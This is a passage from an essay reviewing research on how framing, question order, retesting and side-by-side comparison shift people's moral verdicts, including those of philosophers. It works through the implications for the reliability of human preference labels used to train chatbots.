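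A related finding is also in doubt. Tobia, Gretchen Chapman and Stich reported that the smell of a cleaning product altered philosophers' moral judgments. This is an example of priming, in which an incidental cue is supposed to influence a later judgment. Knobe (2025), in *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, notes that priming research has failed spectacularly to replicate, while research on framing still looks solid. Leaving out the smell study therefore strengthens the case that philosophers' judgments are unsteady.

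The experiment that failed to find the "you" effect tested five biases in all. Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, gave moral philosophers and lay people five stories, each in one of two versions. Besides the change of person, they varied whether a disaster problem was worded in terms of gains or losses, and whether a question mentioned the people saved or the person killed. They also adapted two effects from research on consumer choice, mental accounting (treating equal losses differently depending on how they are categorised) and the decoy effect (adding an option that makes another look better).

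Averaged over the five stories, the presentation shifted the judgments of both philosophers and lay people. The shift was somewhat smaller among philosophers, but the difference was not statistically significant. Results for single stories were more mixed. Describing outcomes as gains or losses had the largest effect, which was clear in both groups. In another story, Carl can divert a shark from five swimmers, but it will then kill a fisherman. Lay people agreed more that Carl should do this when the question ended with the five being saved than when it ended with the fisherman being killed. Philosophers' answers did not differ significantly between the two wordings.

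Philosophers did better than lay people on both of these stories. After correction for Horvath and Wiegmann's five comparisons, the advantage remains significant for gains and losses but not for the shark story. Education in general may also explain part of the advantage. Horvath and Wiegmann compared philosophers with lay people, so their result cannot show that training in philosophy was responsible. The 2015 study compared philosophers with other academics and found no advantage on gains and losses. Horvath and Wiegmann think that nobody could have predicted without experiments where philosophers would do better, and that any claim of expertise now has to be tested separately for each bias.

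Horvath reviews two further experiments, which had mixed results. Wiegmann, Horvath and Karina Meyer gave ethicists a version of Push with the usual two options and another with four intermediate options added. Both versions included pushing and doing nothing, but the ethicists' verdicts on those two options depended heavily on which version they saw first. The order had no significant effect on lay people. Guido Löhr asked philosophers and lay people about several versions of Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give its user a lifetime of pleasant but unreal experiences. The philosophers were somewhat more consistent, but 29% of them gave inconsistent answers.

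Horvath concludes that the intuitive expertise philosophers have claimed is largely a myth. The evidence on order effects supports him well, but the evidence on question wording is less one-sided. The shark story leaves open the possibility that training helps people see through a simple change from "saved" to "killed".

### What this means for hiring expert raters

Better general reasoning does not seem to make people's judgments steadier. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite research in which philosophers did unusually well on arithmetic puzzles with tempting wrong answers, and other research in which intelligence analysts showed larger framing effects on the disease problem than students did. A developer might still have good reasons to hire philosophers, such as their knowledge of the arguments, but the evidence gives no reason to expect their labels to need less counterbalancing than anyone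 else's.

This evidence comes mostly from single verdicts on well-known dilemmas, in short surveys that gave participants no feedback. Horvath thinks the lack of feedback explains much of the result. Chess players study thousands of positions and quickly learn which of their judgments were wrong, whereas philosophers rarely find out that order or wording has influenced a verdict. Andow (2015), in *Expecting moral philosophers to be reliable*, argues that philosophers do get enough feedback. Neither side has tested what would happen if philosophers judged many cases and learned each time whether their answer had changed with the presentation. Such training would not require knowing the right moral answer, because two conflicting verdicts on the same case would reveal the problem. Schwitzgebel and Cushman consider training with feedback more promising than telling people to reflect.

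These experiments also did not ask philosophers to compare two chatbot answers about, say, a user's family quarrel. Specialists might be steadier on practical questions they deal with every day, but the research on realistic cases does not settle this either, since the people who judged Troop and Lagnado's legal cases were overwhelmingly lay people. Giving people a chance to revise their judgments can also make them steadier. In *Fallible but improvable* (2026), a study of repeated moral judgments with 1,313 online participants, people who reconsidered pairs of morally equivalent cases reduced their inconsistency by 38% when they saw both cases on one screen, and by 23% when they saw them separately. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's philosophers judged their cases one after another, so it is unknown how much reconsidering the cases together would have steadied them.

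## How often would the same person's verdict change?

When Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave philosophers a disaster problem, 79% chose the risky programme after reading about deaths and 32% after reading about lives saved. Because the percentages come from two different groups, they don't show how many philosophers would have chosen differently after reading the other version. A preference label records one person's answer on one occasion, so estimating how many labels could have been different requires knowing how often the same person's answer changes.

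### Reading the gap between groups as a probability

Demaree-Cotton proposes a simple way to use published results to estimate how often the same person's verdict would change. Suppose 90% of the people who read a case under Frame A call an act right, but only 20% of those who read it under Frame B do. She infers from this 70-point gap that 70 of every 100 people who read Frame A would have given the opposite verdict under Frame B, and the other 30 would have given the same verdict.

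She applies this to Haidt and Baron's used-car story, in which 88% of participants thought it worse to lie to a friend than to a stranger in one order and 66% did in the other. She takes the 22-point difference to mean that there is a 78% chance that the order did not determine a given participant's answer. Across thirty results that showed an effect, she calculates that 60% to 96% of judgments would stay the same, with an average of 80%.

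The 70% in Demaree-Cotton's example is an average. Ten of the 100 people who read Frame A call the act wrong despite the frame's influence, and she expects none of them to change their verdict under Frame B. All 70 changes must therefore come from the other 90, who each have a 78% chance of changing. She still assigns everyone the average because people cannot know in advance how they will answer or which frame they will read.

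She also considers cases where several irrelevant influences act at once, as when a rater reads a slanted instruction halfway through a queue. If three influences each independently determined 20% of verdicts, at least one of them would determine about 49%. When she wrote, she knew of no research on how such effects combine.

McDonald and three of her later co-authors had already criticised estimates of this kind in *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?* (McDonald, Yin and colleagues, 2019), where they disputed the philosopher Joshua May's claim that framing affects only a minority of moral judgments, and those only slightly. In their 2021 meta-analysis, McDonald and colleagues argue against Demaree-Cotton that a difference between two groups is not the probability that a frame determines a randomly chosen person's judgment, and that treating it as one hides differences between people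 and between kinds of judgment. They misdescribe her figure as an 80% difference, when 80% is the share she expects to stay the same, but their objection does not depend on this mistake.

### What two percentages can establish

The objection is correct, but the group percentages still limit what the flip rate can be. Imagine knowing how each person would answer under both frames. Let *a* be the share who would say yes both times, *b* the share who would say yes under the first frame and no under the second, and *c* the share who would say no under the first and yes under the second. Everyone else would say no both times. If p1 and p2 are the shares who say yes under each frame, then:

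p1 = a + b

p2 = a + c

flip rate = b + c

Subtracting the second line from the first gives p1 − p2 = b − c. So the gap between groups is the difference between the two opposing movements, while the flip rate is their sum. The flip rate exceeds the gap by twice the smaller movement, and the two are equal only if all the movement is in one direction.

There is also an upper limit. Everyone who changes sides says yes once, so the flip rate cannot exceed p1 + p2. Everyone who changes sides also says no once, so it cannot exceed the two shares of no added together, which is 2 − p1 − p2. Together:

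|p1 − p2| ≤ flip rate ≤ min(p1 + p2, 2 − p1 − p2)

In the used-car story, the shares who did not think it worse to lie to a friend were 12% and 34%. The flip rate therefore lies between their difference, 22%, and their sum, 46%. For the philosophers, the shares who avoided the risky programme were 21% and 68%, so between 47% and 89% of them might have chosen differently under the other wording.

Demaree-Cotton's figure for change is therefore a lower bound, and it is exact only if nobody changes their verdict in the direction opposite to the one the frame encourages. Across her thirty results, the lower bounds average 20% and the upper bounds 69%, so the evidence she collected is compatible with anywhere from 31% to 80% of judgments staying the same.

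But the upper bounds are unrealistic. The flip rate in the used-car story would reach 46% only if everyone who denied in one order that lying to a friend was worse affirmed it in the other. People who lean strongly towards an answer will usually lean that way under both frames. If each person's answers under the two frames were independent, the flip rates would be 38% for the used-car story and 60% for the philosophers. The true rates are probably below these figures, but they could still be well above the gap.

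It is even harder to tell from average ratings how many people changed their verdict. Rehren and Blunden (2024), in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, point out that in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's first study, judging Push before Switch changed the rating of Switch by only half a point on a seven-point scale. They consider that small compared with a real reversal of belief, such as coming to think that slavery is unjust after thinking it just. But the average would shift by half a point if half the participants moved by one point without changing sides, or if one in seven moved by three and a half points and nobody else moved.

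### Asking the same people twice

The direct way to find out is to give the same people both versions. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong did this for four types of moral framing effect. They concluded that their results strengthen the case that some moral judgments are unreliable, though not necessarily moral judgments in general.

Studies that test the same people under both descriptions are uncommon. In their meta-analysis, McDonald and colleagues found 19 articles that did this and 86 that compared separate groups. They analysed the two designs separately because the effect sizes are not directly comparable.

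A person asked twice may remember the first version and repeat the answer to seem consistent, so the researcher will count too few changes. They may also compare the versions and revise their view, so the second answer may not be the one they would have given had they seen that version first. In *Fallible but improvable*, participants rated five pairs of morally equivalent cases on a six-point scale, and the two ratings differed in 62% of pairs. The average difference was about one point, so many of these mismatches were differences of degree rather than reversed verdicts. Judging the cases again, one at a time, was enough to make people's ratings more consistent.

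Waiting longer between versions makes it harder for people to remember their first answer, but it also gives them more time to change their verdict for reasons unrelated to the wording.

### How many verdicts change when the case stays the same?

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people, nearly all of them British, to judge the same six dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart. In each dilemma, someone could save a group of people by causing one death. Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it", with "neither" in the middle. Each person saw the dilemmas in the same order both times, with only the characters' names changed to make the stories harder to recognise.

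On average, 49% of ratings changed and 14% crossed the midpoint, meaning the person switched between saying the character should act and saying the character should not. About another 11% moved onto or off the midpoint. The reversals averaged 3.6 points, more than half the length of the scale, so they were not mainly small shifts around the middle.

Participants reversed their verdicts more often on some dilemmas than on others. Only 8% did so on a surgeon who could kill a patient for his organs, and 10% on Footbridge. The highest rate was 20%, for a dilemma in which a visitor to a chemical plant can divert poisonous gas from a room with five workers to a room with one. That case closely resembles Switch, the trolley case that order affects most. People may have weaker views about diverting a threat than about attacking someone directly, though the study did not test this.

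Such results can look more reassuring when reported as a correlation. In an earlier study, Helzer and colleagues compared each person's average answer to five dilemmas on two occasions at least eight days apart. They found a correlation of 0.66 and described the judgments as highly consistent. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found the same average correlation for single dilemmas, even though roughly one verdict in seven reversed.

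There is little sign that reasoning caused most of the reversals. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought 241 of the participants back for a third round a week later and asked whether they had thought about the dilemmas or discussed them with anyone. Only 16% said that this had changed their mind about any dilemma, and they accounted for 19% of the reversals between the first two rounds. Tests of open-minded and reflective thinking hardly predicted who would reverse a verdict. This evidence does not rule out reasoning, because people can misjudge why they changed their minds.

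Verdicts might also change because the dilemmas are difficult. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, expected verdicts on such dilemmas to be less stable than answers to two standard questionnaires about moral values, but all three were about equally stable.

Part of the 14% may also be measurement error. Some people click carelessly in online surveys, and excluding those who fail an attention check, as Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong did, doesn't remove them all. Researchers studying what people believe have reason to discount careless answers. Whether an answer was careless matters less for a training set, because careless labels enter the data along with the rest.

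### Why a framing study needs a retest baseline

Suppose 100 people judge the "kill" version of a case one week and the "save" version the next, and 30 of them change sides. If 14 would have changed sides after reading the same version twice, the new wording raised the flip rate by only 16 percentage points. Researchers can measure this baseline by randomly assigning some participants to a retest with identical wording after the same interval. A figure from another study is a poor substitute, because the rate ranged from 8% to 20% across just six dilemmas.

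The direction of the changes also helps distinguish a framing effect from random wavering. If people waver without any common cause, about as many should move from yes to no as from no to yes, whereas a framing effect moves more people one way than the other. Of the 30 people in the example, 23 might move the way the frame favours and 7 against it, and a comparison of separate groups would then show a gap of only 16 points. With identical wording, separate groups would show no gap except by chance, even though 14% of people would answer differently a week later.

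A retest therefore picks up changes in a person's verdict from one week to the next, which Demaree-Cotton's method leaves out. She asks what a person would have said at that moment if only the frame had differed, so those changes don't count against her answer. No experiment can observe that answer directly, because a person can read a case for the first time only once. For preference labels, changes between occasions count too. If 7% of participants in the used-car story would move against the order effect on another day, the flip rate would be 36%, compared with her 22%.

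### A few changeable people, or many who change sometimes?

An average flip rate of 20% could mean that everyone has a 20% chance of being swayed on each occasion, or that a fifth of people are swayed every time and the rest never. Demaree-Cotton, who notes this distinction, knew of no research on moral judgment that could show which is true.

The 2022 study points towards the first reading, at least when the wording stays the same. The table shows the share of participants who reversed each number of verdicts between the first two rounds, alongside the shares expected if everyone had been equally likely to reverse their verdict on any given dilemma.

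| Verdicts reversed, out of six | Share of participants | Share expected if all were equally changeable |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 41% |
| One | 33% | 40% |
| Two | 16% | 16% |
| Three or more | 5% | 4% |

The two columns are close. Slightly more people than expected reversed nothing, which may mean that some are steadier than others, but with 288 participants a difference of that size could be chance. Nobody reversed more than four of the six verdicts, whereas if a small group had made all the changes, about 14% of participants would have reversed all six and everyone else none. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong likewise conclude that many people each changed their verdicts on a few dilemmas.

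People who reversed a verdict between the first two rounds were more likely to reverse it again in the third, with odds about five times as high as for those who had not. They may have been close to undecided about that dilemma, and so liable to give either verdict each time. A single careless answer in the second round would produce the same pattern, because the verdict would change in that round and change back in the third.

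None of this shows which people are susceptible to framing, because the wording never changed. Demaree-Cotton draws on research into risky choices outside morality, which found that some characteristics make people more prone to certain framing effects but that no group is wholly immune. She suspects the truth about moral framing lies between her two readings.

If reversals are spread this widely, screening raters will remove few reversals. In the 2022 study, excluding the 5% of participants who reversed three or more verdicts would have eliminated only about a fifth of the reversals. Excluding everyone who reversed at least one would have removed more than half the participants, most of whom gave consistent verdicts on at least four of the six dilemmas.

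## Is a verdict that shifts with wording a mistake?

A flip rate measures how many verdicts would change, but not whether any of them is wrong. Calling the changes errors assumes that wording and order obscure a right answer, or at least a settled opinion. Philosophers have examined this assumption closely because of what framing effects might mean for moral knowledge.

### From framing effects to doubt about moral intuitions

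Most people are sure that torturing a child is wrong, though few could derive it from anything more certain. Moral intuitionists hold that such a belief can be justified without support from other beliefs. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong (2008), in *Framing Moral Intuitions*, uses framing effects to argue against them. As Demaree-Cotton sets it out, the argument has four premises:

1. If people form moral intuitions in circumstances that make them unreliable, and ought to know this, those intuitions are unjustified unless people can infer them from something else they believe.
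2. Where moral intuitions are subject to framing effects, they are unreliable.
3. Moral intuitions are subject to framing effects in many circumstances.
4. People ought to know that premise 3 is true.

Moral intuitions therefore need independent support in those circumstances. An intuition could be true and still not give the person who has it enough justification for relying on it.

Premise 2 can be tested without an agreed list of correct moral answers, because someone who gives inconsistent verdicts has made an error whichever verdict is correct. In Demaree-Cotton's example, someone who judges it wrong to divert the trolley is committed to the same verdict when the case is told in a Scottish accent, because the accent cannot affect whether the act is wrong. She thinks the same holds when "save" replaces "kill", so anyone who would give opposite verdicts under the two wordings must be mistaken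 under one of them.

She objects that this might happen too rarely to matter. Eyesight also misleads people sometimes, and they are still justified in believing most of what they see. She therefore amends premise 2 so that intuitions are unreliable only if framing is sufficiently likely to determine them. Framing determines an intuition if the person would have reached an incompatible verdict had only the frame been different. Premise 3 must then claim that framing is sufficiently likely to do this, and she finds that Sinnott-Armstrong assumes a large probability without estimating it. He gives a 45% chance of error as an example of what would defeat justification. She estimates that about 80% of verdicts would stay the same under a different frame, which she tentatively considers enough to justify a belief that later evidence could still overturn.

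These two figures measure different things. Suppose a yes-or-no question has one right answer under both wordings, and people see each wording equally often. Those who would change their answer are wrong under exactly one wording, so they are wrong half the time. Those who would not change are either right both times or wrong both times. If *f* is the flip rate, then:

f/2 ≤ error rate ≤ 1 − f/2

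A flip rate of 20% is compatible with any error rate from 10% to 90%. Framing effects alone would establish an error rate of 45% only if the flip rate were 90%, far above anything experiments have shown. But a low flip rate does not establish reliability either. As Andow (2016) points out in *Reliable but not home free?*, people can be consistently wrong.

Andow is mainly concerned with the strength of intuitions. He imagines John and Jane, who both think it wrong to claim benefits without legal entitlement and both think the state should help people with certain disabilities. John feels strongly about the first and Jane about the second, so they will probably design different benefit systems even though they agree on both points. If framing changes how strongly people feel, it can change their conclusions without reversing any single intuition. In the five-case trolley experiment by Wiegmann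 and colleagues, the average rating for dropping a man through a trapdoor was 3.24 in one order and 2.12 in the other. Both ratings are on the disapproving side of the six-point scale, but Andow calculates a d of 0.74, a large effect. Some of this effect came from different verdicts, since 52% disapproved in one order and 80% in the other.

Andow's point applies to pairwise comparisons. A rater may think one answer is slightly preachy and the other slightly reckless, however the instructions are worded. A small change in the strength of either opinion can still decide which answer they pick.

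May (2019), in *Précis of Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind*, rejects arguments that framing effects discredit moral beliefs in general. He argues that a critic must find an influence that is both morally irrelevant and the main basis of many of those beliefs. The order of cases is morally irrelevant, but May cites Demaree-Cotton's figures as evidence that it doesn't affect the vast majority of moral beliefs. He does accept narrower arguments. For example, research might show that people object to harming pets but not farm animals mainly because pets are cute.

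McDonald, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues reply that framing would be a problem for moral judgments even if May's estimates of its extent were correct. This is plausible if people cannot tell which of their judgments depend on the frame. Someone who knows that one in five of their verdicts depended on the wording, but not which ones, has some reason to doubt them all. But May is right that results from a few kinds of dilemma cannot discredit moral beliefs in general, and for the same reason Demaree-Cotton's thirty results cannot show that the vast majority of moral beliefs are safe.

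Both sides assume that changing the order or wording gives people no good reason to change their verdict, but this is doubtful in some cases.

### When the wording tells the reader something

The psychologist David Mandel argues that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". If so, the two versions of the disease problem describe different prospects. The certain programme might save more than 200 people in the "saved" version and fewer than 200 in the "die" version, so it would make sense to choose it only in the "saved" version.

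Mandel tested this by adding the word "exactly". With the original wording, 58% chose the certain programme when they read about lives saved and 26% when they read about deaths. With "exactly", the figures were 59% and 43%. That halves the gap, but with about 38 people per version, the reduction could be due to chance. Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson repeated the experiment in *Exactly* (Joe and Leif, 2013) with about 98 people per version and found a strong framing effect despite the added word. Their colleague Uri Simonsohn uses "exactly" when he runs the problem in class. Among 250 students over two years, 63% chose the certain programme when the outcomes were described as lives saved and 25% when they were described as deaths.

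Schwitzgebel and Cushman used a different test. If "200 will be saved" means "at least 200", the wording should have affected participants' answers to the second disaster problem as much as their answers to the first. It affected them less, because the earlier problem still influenced their answers. Philosophers who knew the research on framing presumably also knew that the numbers were exact, yet the wording affected them no less than it affected other participants.

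This evidence is indirect, because Schwitzgebel and Cushman did not ask participants how they understood the numbers. A participant could read "200" as a minimum and still be influenced by their previous answer. When Mandel did ask, he found the usual framing effect among people who took the number as a minimum but not among those who took it as exact. People who read the numbers differently may also differ in other ways, so this does not prove that the reading caused the choice. The "at least" reading probably explains some of the framing effect but, given the results with "exactly", is unlikely to explain all of it.

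Two descriptions are logically equivalent if each is true whenever the other is. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames*, argue that a framing effect is irrational only if the descriptions are also information equivalent, meaning that a listener can infer nothing relevant to the choice from which one the speaker uses.

Everyday descriptions often fail this condition. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments in which people more often called a glass "half empty" if it had previously been full. Listeners who heard "half empty" tended to infer that the glass had been full. In another experiment, people describing a research team's record to a manager were more likely to mention its successes if they knew the team was strong. A manager who gives more money to a team with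 "30 successes out of 50" than to one with "20 failures out of 50" may therefore be responding sensibly to the speaker's apparent opinion.

An experiment on basketball shows that such inferences can produce a framing effect by themselves. People valued a player more when they read that he "made 40% of shots" than when they read that he "missed 60%". A second group read one of these descriptions and estimated how a typical player performs. Those who read "made" gave lower estimates, so the player seemed better by comparison. A third group read both percentages, together with an estimate from someone in the second group. They valued the player more when the estimate came from someone who had read "made".

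This defence does not extend easily to the disease problem. Each version of the problem frames both programmes the same way, so the speaker's choice of words does not obviously recommend one over the other. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown what a reader could learn from the wording that would justify switching programmes.

Instructions to raters are more likely to contain such information. If a company asks which answer is "less harmful", raters may infer that it is worried about harm. If it asks which is "more helpful", they may infer that it is worried about needless refusals. A rater whose choice changes with the instructions may reasonably be following what the company seems to want. But the label then partly reflects the company's own instructions, and is weaker evidence of what the rater would have thought without them.

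### When an earlier case gives a reason for the next verdict

The philosophers Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell offer a similar defence of order effects. They describe a process called consistency reasoning, which Rehren and Blunden summarise and criticise. A person notices that they have judged two cases differently despite seeing no morally relevant difference between them. They must either accept the inconsistency or revise whichever verdict is harder to defend. Kumar and Campbell think this process contributes to moral progress, as when someone who learns that women excel in high positions can no longer justify excluding them.

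Some researchers cite order effects in trolley cases as evidence that people reason from one case to the next. Someone who has condemned pushing the man may see no relevant difference when they reach Switch, and conclude that diverting the trolley is wrong too. On this account, their verdict on Switch shifts because they thought about the first case and found a reason in it that also applies to the second.

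Rehren and Blunden object that none of the three papers Kumar and Campbell cite mentions consistency reasoning or tests for it. The same results also have rival explanations. One is Wiegmann and Waldmann's. For another, Rehren and Blunden cite evidence from Horne, Powell and Spino that people update their beliefs unevenly, so a new case changes some verdicts more than others. They also doubt that we can learn much from trolley cases about how people come to accept equality.

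Consistency reasoning should work equally well in either order, and so should a simple wish to look consistent. But in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's larger study, 24% of participants gave Push and Switch the same rating when Switch came first, and 45% did when Push came first. Kumar and Campbell could reply that the similarity is easier to notice after Push, but then order would still determine which reasons people notice.

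Even if the account correctly explained the shift, it would not show that both verdicts on Switch are right. People who revise whichever verdict is harder to defend should reach the same pair of verdicts whichever case they see first, provided they have the same reasons available. If those who start with Push condemn pulling the lever and those who start with Switch approve of it, at least one group has revised the wrong verdict or missed a relevant difference between the cases.

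### When there is no settled view to distort

The person may also have had no earlier view for the wording to distort, and may have formed the preference while answering. Standard theories of rational choice rule this out because they require preferences to be complete, meaning that for any two options, a person must prefer one or be exactly indifferent between them. McKenzie and colleagues argue that rational people need not have complete preferences, since their values are often too imprecise to rank every pair.

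Their numerical example carries over easily to chatbot answers. Suppose a rater thinks one point of honesty is worth somewhere between two and three points of kindness. One answer scores 5 for honesty and 5 for kindness. The rater should prefer it to an answer that scores 4 and 6, because one extra point of kindness cannot make up for the lost point of honesty. But if the other answer scores 4 and 7.5, it gains two and a half points of kindness, which falls within the rater's range, so either choice is consistent with the rater's values.

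This lack of preference is different from indifference. A person who is exactly indifferent between two answers would prefer either one if it were even slightly better. But the rater in the example would still have no preference if the second answer scored 7.6 for kindness instead of 7.5. A similar lack of preference arises when values conflict and the person has no principle for deciding between them. The standard example is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who was torn between fighting the Nazis and staying with his mother.

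When a person doesn't rank either option above the other, the wording can influence their choice without leading them to pick something worse by their own standards. An earlier choice can do the same. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that people who have chosen arbitrarily once may stick to that choice in related problems to avoid inconsistencies that would leave them worse off, a pattern known as coherent arbitrariness. This could produce an order effect even though no verdict was a mistake.

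The argument works better for choices than for moral beliefs. A person may have no preference between two health programmes, but diverting the trolley cannot be both wrong and not wrong. If the question has an answer, someone who calls diverting it wrong under one wording and not wrong under another has made an error, however undecided they felt. McKenzie and colleagues also distinguish having no ranking from failing to work out what one's values imply. In the second case one option is better, and the person may miss it. Preference labels are choices, so the argument is relevant to them. But a developer who asks which answer is more harmful usually wants a judgment about harm, which raters can get wrong.

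A preference label is misleading when raters have no ranking, even though nobody has made a mistake. The Bradley-Terry formula, applied to the philosophers' answers to their first disaster problem, would score the risky programme about 1.3 points above the certain one when the wording was about deaths, and about 0.75 points below it when the wording was about lives saved. At least one of these scores would misrepresent the philosophers' preference if they had a settled one, and if they had none, both would describe a preference that did not exist before the question was asked.

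### A test for people who collect labels

Kahneman proposed that the person choosing should consider both versions and decide whether the differences are important enough to justify different choices. A label collector could apply this rule by showing a sample of raters both versions of an instruction, or both orders of a queue, and asking whether the difference should affect their answers. If they say no but their labels differ, the shift is an error by their own standard.

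Kahneman and Tversky believed that people who show framing effects wish they didn't, but they reported no figures. McKenzie and colleagues cite a 1993 study in which Deborah Frisch asked people who had answered the two versions of the disease problem differently whether both versions deserved the same answer. In one experiment 69% said they did, and in another only 47% did. In McKenzie and colleagues' own experiment, people who had switched programmes rated switching as more reasonable than others did (1.3 versus 0.1 on a scale from −3 to 3). Reading arguments for and against switching barely changed these ratings.

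A collector should put the question to raters who have not yet answered either version, because people who have just switched may be defending what they did. The test also assumes that judgments about what is relevant are steadier than verdicts. Andow (2017), in *Are Intuitions About Moral Relevance Susceptible to Framing Effects?*, offers some support for this. In two experiments with about 200 people each, changing "Abigail" to "you" had no detectable effect on whether people thought a bystander's death counted against an act. But about a quarter of people in the first experiment did not agree that the death counted against the act, and 17% in the second gave inconsistent answers about this for Switch and a case with a push. Some raters will therefore also answer the test unreliably.

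The test gives a clear answer when a description of Switch changes from "save the five" to "kill the one". Both versions tell the reader who will live and who will die, and the question writer has no other information about the trolley that the choice of verb could reveal. A rater who sees the two side by side has no evident reason to approve of one and condemn the other. If the two versions receive different labels, the collector can treat the difference as error.

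Changing the person at the lever from "John" to "you" is harder to classify. Sinnott-Armstrong counts the change as irrelevant, but Demaree-Cotton doubts this, given what people know about themselves. Preference labels can raise the same problem. A developer might ask "Which answer would you give this user?" in one set of instructions and "Which answer should the chatbot give?" in another. Under the first, a nurse might choose the franker answer about a drug dose, because she trusts herself to notice if the user is in danger. Under the second, she might choose the more cautious one. If she saw both instructions, she could reasonably say the difference matters. Her two labels would then be answers to different questions, and the developer would have to decide which one it meant to ask.

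## What happens when people judge two moral options side by side?

Even when raters agree on what a question means, they may answer it differently depending on whether they see one option or two. Marginal Revolution's *On Preferring A to B, while also preferring B to A* (2018), a blog post about an article by Cass Sunstein, illustrates this with two dictionaries. One has twice as many entries as the other but a torn cover. People who see only that dictionary notice the cover, and few of them know whether it has many entries or few for a dictionary. People who see both can tell which has more entries, and the torn cover matters much less to them. The psychologist Christopher Hsee explained such reversals of preference by evaluability, which is how easily people can judge a feature on its own.

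Some features of a moral option are easier to judge when there is another option to compare it with. A brutal killing repels people on its own, but it is easier to judge whether saving five lives is a lot when the alternative saves a hundred. Every pairwise comparison therefore frames the question by showing two options together.

### Rating options apart and together

Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2024), in *Moral preference reversals*, compared separate and joint judgments in six studies with 719 people. Participants read about someone killing one person to save others, either directly to save many people or indirectly, through some intervening mechanism, to save a few. They judged the direct killing worse when they rated each act alone, but judged the indirect killing worse when they rated the two together. This reversal appeared both when different groups made the separate and joint ratings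 and when the same people made both.

*Violations of Procedure Invariance in Moral Judgments of Sacrificial Dilemmas* (Landy, Lemli and colleagues, 2023), a conference poster on this research, gives figures for 305 people and six pairs of stories. The direct killing saved 100 people and the indirect killing saved 5. When each act was rated alone, the direct killing averaged 0.13 and the indirect killing 1.32, where higher means more morally right. When both were on the same page, they averaged 0.59 and 0.50. The change is too large to be chance, and the clear preference for the indirect killing disappeared. Because the last two averages are almost equal, they provide little evidence about whether people who see both acts prefer the direct killing.

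In other experiments, presentation also changed how far apart the ratings of two options were, without fully reversing their order. *Choice Bracketing revisited* repeated one of Hsee's experiments, in which people evaluate two job candidates. The ratings differed by about half a standard deviation when each person saw one candidate, and hardly at all when they saw both. Lemli and Landy (2025), in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, used nine pairs of programmes for treating a fictitious cancer. In each pair, one programme saved more patients and the other spared patients a symptom such as chest pain. People who saw both programmes together rated the one that saved more patients as more ethical, at about 6.6 versus 5.5 on a nine-point scale. People who saw them one after another rated them about equally. Roughly half the participants failed a comprehension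 check, but including them did not change the result.

Barak-Corren and Bazerman (2017), in *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right*, asked 300 participants to make choices instead of giving ratings. One group could drop a man through a trapdoor to save five workers, or do nothing. A second group could divert a runaway boxcar so that it killed one worker instead of three, or do nothing. A third group faced both emergencies at once, with time to pull only one switch. The table compares the third group's choices with a prediction based on the first two groups. The prediction assumes that everyone willing to drop the man would also divert the boxcar, and that anyone willing to do either would choose to save five people over three.

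| Choice | When it was the only possible action | Predicted with both available | Observed with both available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the man, saving five | 41% | 41% | 45% |
| Divert the boxcar, saving three | 75.5% | 34.5% | 18% |
| Do nothing | – | 24.5% | 37% |

Much of the fall in diverting, from 75.5% to 18%, could therefore have happened without anyone changing their mind. Someone who approves of both acts has a good reason to pull the switch that saves more people. The remaining gap of about 16 points is harder to explain this way. A second experiment found a similar pattern.

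Barak-Corren and Bazerman explain this by which reasons people can put into words. A person who wants to save the most lives will drop the man, and a person who thinks it wrong to cause any death will do nothing. Only the Doctrine of the Double Effect favours diverting the boxcar, where the death is a side effect. Earlier research found that few people could state that doctrine when asked to justify their verdicts. If comparing cases makes people look for a principle they can state, the doctrine will lose support even among people whose separate verdicts fit it.

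### When neither option is acceptable

More than a third of the people who faced both emergencies chose to do nothing. A rater who must pick one of two answers doesn't have that option. In their second experiment, Barak-Corren and Bazerman asked participants to suppose their first choice was no longer available. Of the 30 people who had said they would do nothing, 19 chose to drop the man and 9 to divert the boxcar. Adding these second choices to everyone else's first choices gives 65% for dropping the man and 31% for diverting the boxcar. The split was almost the same when the researchers asked what people should do instead of what they would do.

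A forced choice can produce a clear majority for an act that many of its supporters would rather not commit. Berman and Kupor (2020) found that people who refuse a trade-off when they can avoid all harm may find it desirable when some harm is unavoidable. A preference label can be the same whether the rater finds both answers unacceptable or would be happy with either.

### Choosing, rating and matching

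Even when people see both options, the way they are asked to respond affects their judgments. In a choice task they pick an option, in a rating task they score each one, and in a matching task they fill in a missing number to make the two options equally good. Suppose a participant says that a direct killing would have to save 20 people to be as right as an indirect killing that saves 5. This implies that a direct killing that saves 100 is better than the indirect one.

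Economists assume that equivalent tasks should produce the same ranking, a principle called procedure invariance. Landy and colleagues found large violations of it in experiments they presented on a poster. People who chose between the acts favoured the direct killing in 60% of pairs, but the answers of people who did the matching task favoured it in 92%. When they compared rating with matching, the figures were 53% and 93%. When 134 students did both kinds of task about two weeks apart, the figures were 53% for choosing or rating and 86% for matching.

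One explanation is that matching draws attention to the numbers by making people work out how many lives saved would offset the violence, while choosing and rating let them rely on an overall impression. Matching may also push people towards a particular answer, because asking how many lives would make a killing right implies that some number would, and people who disagree have no obvious way to say so. This makes it doubtful that the matching answers are closer to what people really believe.

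Lemli and Landy found the same pattern with cancer treatments. Participants favoured the programme with better survival in 85% of pairs when matching and 60% when choosing or rating. When 138 students did two of the tasks at least 13 days apart, the figures were 59% and 44%. Nearly half of the students' responses reversed between tasks, although the overall gap was only 15 points. Averaged over the nine pairs, about 29% of responses shifted towards better survival in the matching task and 17% shifted away from it. The study did not retest students on the same task, so it is unclear how many responses would have reversed anyway.

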